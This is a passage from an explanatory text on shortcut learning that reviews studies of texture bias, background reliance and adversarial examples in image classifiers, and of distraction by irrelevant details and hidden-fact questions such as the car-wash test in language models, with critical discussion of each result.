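4. The experimenters set aside every answer that matched neither the shape nor the texture, and worked out what share of the rest followed the shape.

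People followed the shape in 95.9% of these answers. ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, followed it in 22.1%, and the other three networks in 17.2% to 42.9%.

Much of this reliance on texture came from the training data. When the experimenters repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, texture no longer predicted the label, and a ResNet-50 trained on these pictures followed the shape in 81% of its answers. They also tested a network that can only combine evidence from patches of 9 × 9 pixels, far too small to show an outline. Its top five guesses included the right label for 70% of ordinary ImageNet photographs but 10% of the repainted ones. So a network can do quite well on ImageNet by using small surface details, and training on it does little to make a network use outlines.

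Ignoring texture discards useful evidence, though, such as a cat's fur. The network trained only on repainted pictures got 60% of ordinary ImageNet photographs right, against 76% for the standard one. A network trained on both kinds of picture, and then a little more on the ordinary kind, did slightly better than the standard one.

### Is there a texture bias at all?

For years, the accepted account was that CNNs are biased towards texture, but this is now disputed. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) found several faults in the original test. The transferred textures carried bits of outline with them. They covered the background as well as the object, so texture took up more of the picture than shape did. And people answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

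Burgert and colleagues' larger objection is that a conflict test measures which of two conflicting cues a network follows, but not how much it depends on either cue in an ordinary photograph. To measure that dependence, they damaged one kind of information at a time. They cut photographs into a 3 × 3 or 6 × 6 grid and shuffled the pieces, smoothed away fine texture while keeping the edges, or removed the colour. Twenty people and a dozen networks classified the results. The table gives the share of original accuracy that some of them kept.

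| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| DeiT | 93.8% | 73.0% | 92.6% | 96.9% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

DeiT is a vision transformer, a network that cuts a picture into patches and passes information among them. OpenAI's CLIP learned from pictures paired with captions. The CLIP model here also uses a vision transformer to process images, and it is the same size as DeiT.

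The basic ResNet-50's performance fell far more under the fine shuffle than under the smoothing. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the model relies mainly on local shape (an object's parts and contours) rather than texture. But this assumes that the shuffle and the smoothing do comparable damage. If the shuffle destroys more of the information that identifies an object, we would expect a larger loss anyway.

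Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to measure the damage from blurring, which removes texture, and from warping, which distorts shape, on one scale. They describe each picture by a fixed set of hand-designed measurements and compute *J*, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. The damage is 1 − *J*(damaged)/*J*(clean), so 0 means the categories are as easy to tell apart as before. At equal damage on this scale, all five CNNs they tested lost more accuracy from blurring than from warping, which is the opposite of the 2025 conclusion.

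It isn't a clean reversal, because Jiang and colleagues also replaced the shuffle with the warp, arguing that shuffled pieces create false edges. Their scale is also limited because two pictures that have lost the same amount by hand-designed measurements may not have done so for a network or a person.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked people what they could see in the conflict pictures. People's agreement about the textures was only 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. CNNs did even worse, naming the shape's category for 4% of the pictures and the texture's for 21% when all their usual labels were allowed. When only the test's own categories counted, the figures were 20% and 30%. The famous percentages leave out answers that matched neither cue, so for networks like these they would describe only about half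 of the pictures.

Kim and colleagues built a replacement benchmark from 20 categories that people and networks recognise easily, ten by shape (such as clocks) and ten by texture (such as strawberries). ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49 on this benchmark, almost exactly even, compared with 0.77 on the old pictures. However, each new picture shows only one cue, so the benchmark measures how well a network can use shape or texture alone, rather than which cue it favours when both are present. The two scores therefore contradict each other less directly than they seem to.

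The term "texture bias" probably overstates what any of these tests can establish. The comparison with people is better supported. In Burgert and colleagues' experiment, people kept more of their accuracy than any of the twelve networks under every kind of image damage. People could lose the texture, the colour or the arrangement of the parts and still manage with the remaining cues, so their advantage didn't come from a single correct cue that the networks had missed. Newer networks are much better at this than the CNNs of 2018, and CLIP comes within about three percentage points of people in every condition. However, most of the test photographs were ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with great confidence, so they were easy to classify before they were damaged.

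### Changing the background

In the cow example, the misleading cue lies outside the object altogether. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, measured how much such cues matter:

1. They sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, fish and vehicle.
2. They cut out each object and pasted it onto the background of another photograph from the same class, so a dog went onto another dog's background.
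3. They pasted the same objects onto backgrounds from randomly chosen classes.
4. They subtracted a network's accuracy in step 3 from its accuracy in step 2.

Pictures with a background from the same class serve as a control, because cutting and pasting lowers accuracy by itself. An ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 classified 96.2% of the original photographs correctly, 82.3% with a same-class background and 76.3% with a random one. The misleading background accounts for only 6 of the about 20 points lost between the original photographs and the random backgrounds. The gap between same-class and random backgrounds was 6 to 14 points across five ImageNet-trained networks, and 13 to 22 across five trained only on the nine classes.

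Backgrounds also carry a lot of information. Networks trained on pictures with the object removed still classified 40–50% of pictures correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. When the experimenters searched for the worst background for each object, they found one that made a network name the background's class instead for 87.5% of the objects. We can infer little from this figure about the effect of a typical background.

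Two of their results bear directly on the theory. Increasing the training data sixteenfold improved accuracy but hardly changed the gap, just as adding photographs from the same region does not help the camel classifier. When they trained a network on objects with random backgrounds, so that the background no longer predicted the object, the network mostly stopped using the background. Its accuracy on pictures with random backgrounds rose by 17.3 points, although it did somewhat worse on ordinary photographs.

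Better ImageNet classifiers were better at using backgrounds to identify images, but also less easily misled by them. In *Why Do Our Models Learn?*, a talk about this work, Madry (2020) compares this with people, who take longer to recognise a colleague they meet on holiday but do recognise them. The comparison is plausible, but Xiao and colleagues report no test of people on their pictures. Since people can recognise most ImageNet objects without the background, they infer that networks rely on backgrounds more than people do.

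Backgrounds can be wrong for an object to different degrees. A dog, for example, is hardly out of place on a wolf's background. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, tested a range of mismatches. They painted out the original object in 1,137 scenes and inserted others that ranged from very similar to very different. Across 35 networks, accuracy fell steadily as the mismatch grew, by about 9 to 19 points in total. The decline remained after they allowed for the object's size and position. The problem that Xiao and colleagues measured therefore persists, but it grows gradually, with no point of sudden failure.

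The similarity scale comes from how image classifiers arrange their categories, and nobody has checked it against human judgements. A scale based on distances between word meanings gave quite a different curve. Against some backgrounds, more often human surroundings than natural ones, objects became easier to recognise the less they seemed to belong there.

### Familiar objects in unusual positions

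A network tested on pasted pictures may be reacting to the pasting itself. *ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) avoided this problem by using real photographs. Contributors photographed household objects at home, following instructions that varied the background, rotation and viewpoint at random, so a chair might lie on its back on a bed. The photographs are used only for testing, so a network can't learn their quirks during training.

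*ObjectNet* reports that the performance of existing recognition systems dropped by 40–45% on its photographs compared with other benchmarks. People rarely find the photographs confusing, according to TechTalks' *Why computer vision algorithms need new benchmarks* (2019). The article gives only this impression of human performance, with no figure to compare with the networks' drop.

The drop in accuracy is much larger than in the background tests, but it is harder to interpret because several things change at once. A chair lying on its back on a bed appears at an unusual angle, in an unusual setting, and alongside other objects. Ali Borji pointed out in 2020 that the networks had to classify whole cluttered scenes, and that cropping each photograph to the object recovered part of the lost accuracy.

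Broader training recovered more of the lost accuracy. Radford and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2021 that CLIP and an older CNN both scored about 76% on ImageNet, while on ObjectNet CLIP scored about 72% and the CNN about 33%. Only the CNN had been trained on ImageNet's own training photographs, which gave it an advantage on ImageNet but not on ObjectNet. This is good evidence for Shah's view that breadth of training matters. It also means that the original ObjectNet result describes the networks of 2019 and should not be generalized to all image classifiers.

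### Waterbirds: is the bird missing, or outvoted?

When a network classifies a duck in a forest as a landbird, the error alone doesn't show whether the network doesn't represent the duck's features or gives the trees too much weight.

Sagawa, Koh, Hashimoto and Liang made the standard dataset for studying this in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2020). They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto scenes of land or water. The task is to say whether the bird is a waterbird or a landbird. In training, the background matches the bird 95% of the time:

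| Bird | Background | Training pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | Land | 3,498 |
| Landbird | Water | 184 |
| Waterbird | Water | 1,057 |
| Waterbird | Land | 56 |

In the test pictures, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water. The experimenters measure accuracy for each of the four combinations of bird and background. They also report an average weighted by each combination's share of the training pictures.

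After ordinary training, a network scored about 97% on average but only about 60% on its worst group. The average barely reflects this weakness because the two mismatched groups make up just 5% of the training mix. A network that relied entirely on the background, and got every mismatched bird wrong, would still average 95%. The actual network had also classified all 56 waterbirds on land correctly during training. It could apparently memorise so few pictures without learning a rule that worked on new ones.

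Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson then tried retraining only the last layer of a classifier, in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022). The last layer multiplies each feature computed by the earlier layers by a weight, then adds up the results to get a score for each answer. The weights 2.94 and 2.20 do the same job in the camel example. They trained a network on Waterbirds in the ordinary way, froze the earlier layers, and fitted a new last layer on a few hundred held-out pictures, with equal numbers from all four groups. Accuracy on the worst group rose from about 75% to about 93%, while average accuracy fell from about 98% to 94%.

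This is strong evidence against the idea that the network lacks the relevant feature, because a last layer can only reweigh the features it receives. If the frozen features had not distinguished ducks from sparrows on either background, no set of weights could have got 93% of the hardest group right. The features already contained information about the bird, but the weights on bird and background needed a better balance.

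Before the repair, the network already got most of its worst group right, even though every picture in that group had a misleading background, so it must have been using the bird to some extent. The result is often summarised as "represented but not used" (claim 2 in the earlier list), but "used, but with too little weight" (claim 3) fits better.

There are several reasons to be cautious about this result. The network had already trained on ImageNet, which has dozens of bird categories, and may have learned about birds there. A network trained only on the 4,795 Waterbirds pictures might well lack the features that made the repair possible. Retraining also uses labelled examples, and a new last layer can build a bird detector from features that the original network never combined. In that case, the repair would show that the original network had those features, but not that it represented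 the bird. The most direct test would be to intervene on the bird features inside the original network.

The repair also relied on people to judge which of the network's features mattered. To balance the four groups, the experimenters had to know that the background was the misleading cue and label it in every picture.

Bersch and colleagues studied the same question without retraining anything. They examined a vision transformer that combines evidence from its patches into a single summary and bases its answer on that summary. They checked which class each patch indicated and found that, in some wrong answers, many patches still pointed to the right object. In these "found-but-lost" cases, the patches moved further towards the right object in the last layer, while the summary moved away from it. The right class was still among the network's top five in 98.7% of these cases, usually in second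 place.

A simple rule that sometimes swapped the classifier's first and second choices, based partly on how compact the evidence for each was in the picture, raised accuracy by 5.7 points. It corrected 4,277 errors in which the right answer had ranked second, and made 456 right answers wrong. However, the experimenters tuned and scored the rule on the same pictures, and they say they haven't established what causes these errors.

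Their other results are a reason not to generalize from Waterbirds to every background error. As the mismatch between object and background grew, most of the additional errors were ones in which few patches pointed to the object at all. Errors in which the model found the object but still gave the wrong answer became only slightly more common. Many failures on these pictures therefore look more like missing evidence than evidence given too little weight, although the information may survive in some form that this method can't read.

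### Models that learn from pictures and captions

Training image classifiers on captions seems like a promising way to reduce their reliance on shortcuts. A caption such as "a cow on the beach" names the animal and the place separately, so a network trained to match millions of pictures with their captions might learn to distinguish the two.

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed on whether learning from language makes image classifiers more like people. CLIP came closest to people in the damage tests, and Burgert and colleagues suggest that language was the reason. Their results also give reason to doubt this, because DeiT, a network of the same size trained without captions, scored less than three points lower on the hardest test. CLIP also learned from far more pictures than most of its rivals, so its advantage could come from the pictures rather than the words. Kim and colleagues found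 a preference for shape in all three versions of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, but also in DINOv2, which learns from pictures alone.

Learning from captions evidently does not stop backgrounds from affecting what CLIP recognises. In tests by Bersch and colleagues, CLIP's accuracy fell as the background became less fitting for the object, much as it did for networks trained without captions. When shown a background with no object in it, CLIP guessed the missing object less often than many other networks did, so it may infer less from a scene.

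Captions repeat much of the pattern in the photographs, because people write about cows in fields more than about cows on beaches. They help when they describe unusual combinations, and a large enough collection contains many of those.

### How much a network accepts as a cat

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) considered all possible images, not only those that contain an object, and asked which ones a network confidently calls a cat. They used the answer to explain adversarial examples, the imperceptibly altered images that Ilyas and colleagues traced to faint but useful patterns.

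They define a class's *perceptual manifold* as the set of all images to which the network gives that class a probability above 90%. To find members of the set, they start from random coloured noise and adjust the pixels step by step in whatever direction makes the network more confident, stopping once it passes 90%. Then they measure in how many directions the resulting images vary. One of their measures is the participation ratio

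*d* = (Σ*λ*)² / Σ*λ*²,

where each *λ* is the amount of variation along one independent direction. If images varied equally in three directions and not at all in any other, *d* would be 3²/3 = 3.

The smallest images in the study come from CIFAR-10, a collection with ten classes. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels and three colours, so it consists of 3,072 numbers. Photographs of one class had a participation ratio of about 10, while the images that a standard network accepted as one class had a ratio of about 3,060, which means they varied in nearly every possible direction. A second method, based on distances between neighbouring images, gave about 20 for the photographs and at least 500 for the network's set. For the larger ImageNet images, the participation ratios were roughly 20 for the photographs and over 130,000 for the network's set, out of a possible 150,528.

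Most of the images that a network accepts as members of a class look like noise to a person. If these images lie in almost every direction, some lie close to any given photograph, and a small change to a photograph of a dog is enough to make the network label it a cat. Salvatore and colleagues work this out for a simplified case in which the accepted set is a *d*-dimensional ellipsoid (a stretched ball) placed at random among images of *D* numbers. The squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is then roughly (*D* − *d*)/6, plus a term that depends on the ellipsoid's size. For CIFAR-10, the squared distance falls from about 500 when *d* is small to about 50 when *d* equals *D*.

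This argument gets the direction of the effect right but not its size. The standard attack on CIFAR-10 may change each number in an image by at most 8/255, which limits the squared distance to 3,072 × (8/255)², or about 3. A gap of 50 would still be far too wide to cross. Measurements of 18 real networks provide better evidence. The networks that withstood attacks best accepted images that varied in fewer directions, and random noise had to be changed more before those networks accepted it. This is a correlation, and training against attacks could produce both effects without one causing the other.

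CLIP scores how well a picture matches a piece of text. An ordinary photograph of a cat scores about 0.3 against a caption such as "an image of a cat". Salvatore and colleagues required a score of at least 0.6 and still found matching images in nearly every direction. These images looked like noise, yet they scored higher against their caption than real photographs usually do against theirs. The set of images that met the threshold was just as large for a caption of random letters as for a meaningful one.

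Even the most robust networks had a ratio of about 250 on CIFAR-10, compared with 10 for photographs. For these networks, the images made from noise began to look like a recognisable horse, dog or deer only in the few classes whose accepted images varied least.

The comparison with people is the weakest part of the argument, because nobody tested human subjects. The "human" figure of 10 or 20 describes photographs of cats, but people also recognise cats in drawings, in cartoons and through heavy static on a screen. A person still sees a cat if every pixel of a cat photograph changes by an invisible amount, so strictly speaking the images that people accept as cats also extend in all 3,072 directions. They presumably don't extend far in most of them, and the participation ratio partly allows for this, but a measurement would need people to judge images sampled from well beyond the photographs.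 Even without that measurement, it is clear that networks confidently classify as cats a vast number of images in which no person would see one. Ordinary training doesn't teach a network to reject these images, because it uses only photographs that each have a correct label.

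## Language models given irrelevant or altered information

Text is easier to alter than a photograph, because an experimenter can add a sentence instead of cutting out an animal and pasting it onto a new background. School arithmetic suits this kind of test because a word problem has one right answer and usually contains only the numbers needed to reach it. Using every number therefore works for most word problems, much as looking for grass works for recognizing cows photographed in pastures. An LLM that learned from such problems could easily have learned to use every number as a shortcut.

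### One sentence too many

Here is one problem written twice, the second time with an idle sentence:

- Jessica is six years older than Claire. Claire will turn 20 in two years. How old is Jessica now?
- Jessica is six years older than Claire. Claire will turn 20 in two years. Twenty years ago, Claire's father was three times as old as Jessica. How old is Jessica now?

Jessica is 24 in both versions. The sentence about the father is a *distractor*, irrelevant information added to a problem. A model that solves the first version but not the second can do the arithmetic, so the extra sentence must have contributed to the failure.

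Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, used this problem in slightly different words, along with many others like it:

1. They took 100 problems from GSM8K, a standard collection of more than 8,000 school problems. They chose problems that a model could already solve with at least one common way of prompting.
2. They added one idle sentence to each problem, in many versions. Some sentences kept to the topic of the problem, some mentioned a relative or neighbour of one of its characters, and some contained a number of about the same size as the numbers that mattered.
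3. They checked by hand that each sentence was acceptable English and left the answer unchanged.

Their main model was code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from the generation before ChatGPT. When prompted to write out its steps, it solved 95% of the original problems but only 72% of the versions with a distractor. For only 6% of the original problems, it solved every distractor version they tried.

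One problem was to calculate how much a woman spends on soap in a year if a bar costs $8 and lasts two months. The correct answer is $48. After the experimenters added a sentence about a neighbour who buys shampoo every ten months, the model answered $96, $960 or $192, depending on the style of prompt.

The experimenters had picked problems that the models could solve in their original form, so almost any change to the text might have lowered the scores. But accuracy was 81% when the irrelevant sentence was off topic, such as one about somebody's shoe size, and 63% when it was on topic. The model could therefore partly tell what belonged in the calculation, and it failed more often when the irrelevant sentence looked relevant.

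When the model solved each problem 20 times, at least one of the 20 answers was right for 99.7% of the problems, and taking the most common answer raised accuracy to 88%. Adding an instruction to feel free to ignore irrelevant information also raised accuracy, from 72% to 78%. This is hard to explain if the model had no way of telling relevant from irrelevant information. It seems to fit claim 3 from the opening list better, with the distractor sometimes outweighing the facts that mattered.

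Shi and colleagues cite psychological studies in which irrelevant information also made some children, and even adults, worse at solving problems. But Shi and colleagues report no human scores on the problems they gave the models, so we can't tell from their results whether the models were more easily distracted than people.

### The small kiwis

A year later, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) made a harder version of the test in *GSM-Symbolic*. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and used a program to fill in new names and numbers, generating 50 versions of each. Then they added what they called "no-op" (short for "no operation") clauses, which sound relevant but require no calculation.

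In the paper's best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

All the models did worse with a no-op clause. The table shows some of them.

| Model | New names and numbers | With a no-op clause |
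|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88.3% | 30.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.6% | 18.6% |
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 18.0% |

Leaked test items are a common worry with GSM8K, because its problems have been public since 2021 and some models may have seen the answers in training. Results on the same problems with new numbers help to separate the effect of leaks from that of distraction. GPT-4o solved 95% of the original problems and 94.9% of those with new numbers, so memorised answers do not explain its high score or its 32-point fall with a no-op clause added. Other models may have benefited from leaks. Gemma 2 9B fell from 87% to 79% when only names and numbers changed, although Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that drops of this kind are not statistically significant under a test that some other researchers prefer.

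Another objection is that a model may be right to use the extra information. The philosopher Paul Grice pointed out that listeners normally assume that what a speaker mentions is relevant, and this assumption helps students solve school problems. One no-op item asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" three of the loaves and two of the muffins. The official answer is $60, which includes the donated food. Both o1 models excluded it and answered $39. Many people might do the same, because the donation has no other obvious purpose in the question.

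The objection doesn't apply to the kiwi item, because small kiwis still count as kiwis. It also doesn't apply to an item that asks what Liam should pay now and adds that prices were 10% lower last year, yet o1-preview took 10% off. Some of the drop in the table may still come from unfair items. Measuring how much would require human scores on each item, which Mirzadeh and colleagues don't give.

They also tried to teach the models to ignore the irrelevant clause by showing them eight worked solutions to the same problem, with different numbers and without the clause. This made little difference to several models, though some of the weaker ones improved a lot. Eight worked examples of other problems that contained irrelevant clauses didn't help the two models for which they report results. They conclude that the models aren't capable of genuine logical reasoning and instead imitate steps from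 their training data.

The scores don't fully support that claim. A system that turned every number into an operation would get every kiwi-type problem wrong, but o1-preview solved 77% of the no-op items. The results do show that these models had something like the "use every number" habit, and that it often overrode a correct reading of the problem.

### What newer models do with idle information

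The scores above are for models from 2022 to 2024. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) built a successor test that generates each problem from a graph of quantities, which let them control exactly which irrelevant quantities to include. They found that LLMs were still significantly sensitive to distractors, which affected both the steps the models chose and their arithmetic.

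Training the models on problems with strong distractors made them better at ignoring distractors, even in problems unlike those they trained on. The camel calculation would predict some improvement of this kind.

Some evidence from 2026 suggests that the simplest distractors no longer affect language models much. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added an irrelevant clause, such as one saying that a couch has a light gray fabric cover, to 97 questions about everyday choices. This shifted the average choice by at most about two percentage points across ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

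A detail about a fabric cover is much easier to ignore than one about five small kiwis, though, because it contains no number that a model could use in a calculation. Comparable scores for current models on the no-op items are hard to find and would be hard to interpret. The kiwi problem has been on the internet since 2024, so a model that gets it right today may have seen it before.

### A reordered alphabet

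Distractors test whether a model can ignore irrelevant information. Researchers can also change a fact that nearly always holds, tell the model about the change, and check whether it uses the new fact or the old one.

The best-studied example is a letter puzzle. If *a b c d* changes to *a b c e*, what should *i j k l* change to? Most people answer *i j k m*, because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. The altered version of the puzzle comes with a new alphabet. If *m* and *x* have swapped places in it, *x* comes straight after *l*, and the same rule now gives *i j k x*. A solver that uses the familiar alphabet as a shortcut would still answer *i j k m*, which is now wrong.

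Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 could solve ordinary letter puzzles without training on them. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, suspected that it might be reciting training data, since both such puzzles and the ordinary alphabet are common in text. They gave GPT-3 and human volunteers puzzles with an invented alphabet and with steps of two letters instead of one. GPT-3 did worse on these than on the ordinary puzzles. Hodel and West used the human answers mainly to check that the new puzzles were fair.

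Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, extended the comparison to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and to several kinds of alphabet, including some made of symbols. The models again did worse when the alphabet changed, and GPT-4 performed much worse than people.

Webb and his colleagues replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) that the failures come from counting. The problems require working out each letter's position in an unfamiliar alphabet, and LLMs are bad at counting. On this view, GPT-4 can reason by analogy but miscounts the letters' positions. To test this, they let GPT-4 write and run a short program to find each position. It then did about as well as people, but without the program it did significantly worse, at about the level the critics had found.

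Lewis and Mitchell also asked the models directly which letter comes just after, or just before, a given letter in the new alphabet, which partly tests whether trouble with counting explains the failures. When a puzzle moves a letter by one place, the final answer needs only this lookup. If a model can do it and still fails the puzzle, trouble with counting can't be the whole explanation. The check covers less of what a model needs for puzzles with longer steps, and a model that can find one neighbouring letter may still make mistakes when it has to track several letters and work out the rule as well.

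Besides counting, the program turns *i j k l* into 9, 10, 11, 12, so the puzzle then runs on ordinary whole numbers. The test was meant to make GPT-4 reason in an unfamiliar order, and with the program it no longer had to. The result is still good evidence against claim 1, because GPT-4 would not have known what to look up unless it could find the abstract rule and recognise that the new alphabet mattered. But it doesn't show whether GPT-4 could keep track of the new order without help, as people did. All of these models are now old, and newer ones usually work through a problem in writing before they answer, which may make the lookup easier.

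### The car has to be there

So far, the text has included the facts that decide the answer, but many everyday questions depend on a fact that nobody would think to mention. This is close to the broader form of the frame problem.

In February 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon said they wanted to wash their car and asked four chat assistants whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four recommended walking, according to Jo's *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026). The distance given in the question doesn't matter, because the car has to be at the car wash.

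The question spread quickly, and Opper, a company that sells access to AI models, tested 53 of them on it ten times each. Wunderlich reports the results in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*. The models had to choose between "walk" and "drive" and give a reason. They chose "drive", the right answer, in 106 of 530 runs, or 20%. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok-4, chose it every time, and 33 never did. GPT-5 chose it in seven of its ten runs.

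Opper also had a survey company put the same forced choice to 10,000 people, and 71.5% of them chose to drive. Only seven of the 53 models did better. Opper sells tools for giving models extra context, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. Ten runs also give only a rough score for any one model. But neither point is enough to explain the gap between 20% and 71.5%.

More than a quarter of the people chose to walk. Some were probably answering too quickly. Others may have assumed, as Grice would predict, that the questioner mentioned the distance because it mattered and offered two options because both made sense. People can therefore get this question wrong through haste or a natural assumption, even when they know where a car has to be to get washed. It would be odd to treat the same answer from a model as proof that it lacks that knowledge.

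Some of the models' stated reasons support the same conclusion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that driving might make sense if the car had to go through the car wash, but still chose walking. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it, even though the car would still be at home.

The instructions given with the question also affect the answer. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a 100-metre version of the question with three sets of instructions. The model recommended driving in all 20 runs when the instructions contained only a framework for step-by-step reasoning. It recommended driving in 6 of 20 runs when the same framework was part of a longer set written for a commercial product, and in none when the framework was part of another long set.

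In the condition with 6 right answers, the scoring program found 7 responses that said the car had to be at the car wash, but only 2 of those 7 recommended driving. So even when the model stated the deciding fact, it usually didn't reach the right answer. The other 4 right answers did not mention that fact.

### Right answers that don't depend on the fact

A model could also answer "drive" because it has learned that driving is the safer answer to such questions. In Opper's test, Perplexity's Sonar models justified driving by arguing that producing the food to replace the calories burned by walking pollutes more than driving 50 metres.

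Li and colleagues therefore tested models on pairs of questions. In one question, an unstated fact rules out the tempting answer, and in the other, a small edit makes that fact no longer apply. For example, someone going to the car wash to buy a gift card instead of to wash a car can walk there, and someone moving a lamp instead of a couch can carry it. A model that uses the relevant fact should answer the two questions in a pair differently.

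They made 100 such pairs. Claude drafted the texts, but human raters decided the right answers and which pairs to keep, and the experimenters fixed each batch before showing it to any model. For each model they measured *p*<sub>A</sub>, how often it chose the cautious option (such as driving) when the hidden fact applied, and *p*<sub>R</sub>, how often it still chose that option after the edit had removed the fact. Selectivity is the difference:

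*S* = *p*<sub>A</sub> − *p*<sub>R</sub>.

A model scores 1 if it always follows the fact and 0 if it always outputs "drive", even though always outputting "drive" gets every question of the first kind right.

| | *p*<sub>A</sub> | *p*<sub>R</sub> | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
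| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a hidden fact, but in 18% of its answers to the edited questions it responded as if the fact still applied. Nine of the ten models were less selective than the raters. The human score is somewhat inflated, because Li and colleagues kept only the questions on which at least four out of five raters agreed. Still, the best models come close to the human score, and all of them are clearly sensitive to unstated facts.

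The models did worst when the hidden fact was that some object has to be at the destination, as in the original question. They chose the right action in 73% of these cases, compared with 92% or more for other kinds of hidden fact. When asked about crossing the street to have new tyres put on a car, they chose to drive only 46% of the time on average.

Paired questions also help when test items have leaked. The car wash question has been discussed so widely that newer models may have learned the answer from the discussion. A model that has memorised "drive" will get the original right, but will probably also answer "drive" when the task is to buy the gift card 50 metres away.

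### How much the hidden fact weighs

Li and colleagues also tested how the hidden fact and the distance combine. They varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and measured the probability that each of seven models with public weights gave to "walk" and to "drive" as an immediate answer. They repeated this for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking is sensible if the shop is near. The score is the natural logarithm of the odds of walking, the same scale as the weights in the camel example.

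None of the seven models properly used the fact about the car. If they had, they would have favoured driving at every distance. Instead, their preference for walking fell with distance in much the same way for both trips, and the only difference was that it was lower by a roughly constant amount for the car wash.

Qwen3-32B, for instance, scored +8.4 for coffee and +4.9 for the car wash when each was 10 metres away. Even the car wash score means the model was about 130 times as likely to choose walking as driving. It favoured walking to a car wash one kilometre away and switched to driving at two kilometres, whereas for coffee it switched at five.

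This is an unusually clear example of claim 3. The purpose of the trip should make the distance irrelevant, but the model treats it as one more factor to add to the distance. GPT-OSS-120B, the only model that favoured driving to the car wash at every distance, did so because its preference for walking was weak to begin with.

These are first reactions, however, since the experimenters did not let the models write anything before answering. GPT-OSS-120B itself chose to drive in only one of ten runs of Opper's test, where it had to give a reason. The shape of the curves may therefore be weak evidence of how models answer after thinking a question through.

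### Noticing the problem and going ahead anyway

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,145 requests that can't work as stated, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or paying with a photograph of banknotes. Each request includes numbers that could lead a model to start calculating. A model passes if it points out the problem and doesn't supply a plan. The best of the 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 55% of the time, and the worst, MiniMax-M2.7, passed 9%. Models passed less often on requests with more irrelevant numbers, which suggests that being distracted by irrelevant information and missing relevant facts are related problems.

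These percentages are a poor guide to ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues kept revising the requests and selected versions that a strong model failed. The test also has no matching set of feasible requests, so a model that objected to everything would get a perfect score. This makes it hard to judge their proposed remedy of telling models to check first whether a task is feasible, even though it raised the pass rate substantially. In Li and colleagues' paired test, a similar instruction to list the necessary conditions first made GPT-5.4 no better at catching hidden facts and five percentage points more likely to find one that wasn't there.

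In many cases, a model mentioned the problem and then carried out the request anyway. Wu and colleagues took these cases from four models and asked again about the fact alone, without the task. The model gave a sound answer in more than 90% of them. They conclude that the models have the necessary common sense but that the framing of the task suppresses it.

The conclusion is convincing for those cases, though not very surprising, since the models had already shown that they noticed the problem. But Claude Opus 4.7 carried out the request with no sign of noticing a problem in 31% of its answers, and several other models did so in about 60%. Wu and colleagues didn't repeat the question in these cases, which could fit either claim 1 or claim 2.

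## Probing: what networks represent inside

A model that plans to carry water in a slotted spoon may have failed to represent the slots, or it may have represented them without using them in the plan. The plan looks the same in both cases. But researchers can record every number a network computes on the way to an answer, and they can change those numbers partway through to see whether the answer changes. They can't do either in comparable detail with a human brain.

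### Building a probe

Each layer of a network produces a list of activations, written as a vector *h*. In a small network, *h* might hold 512 numbers. Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether *h* contains some property of the input, such as whether the current word is a noun or a verb:

1. Run the network on many words whose part of speech the experimenter already knows, and record *h* at one layer.
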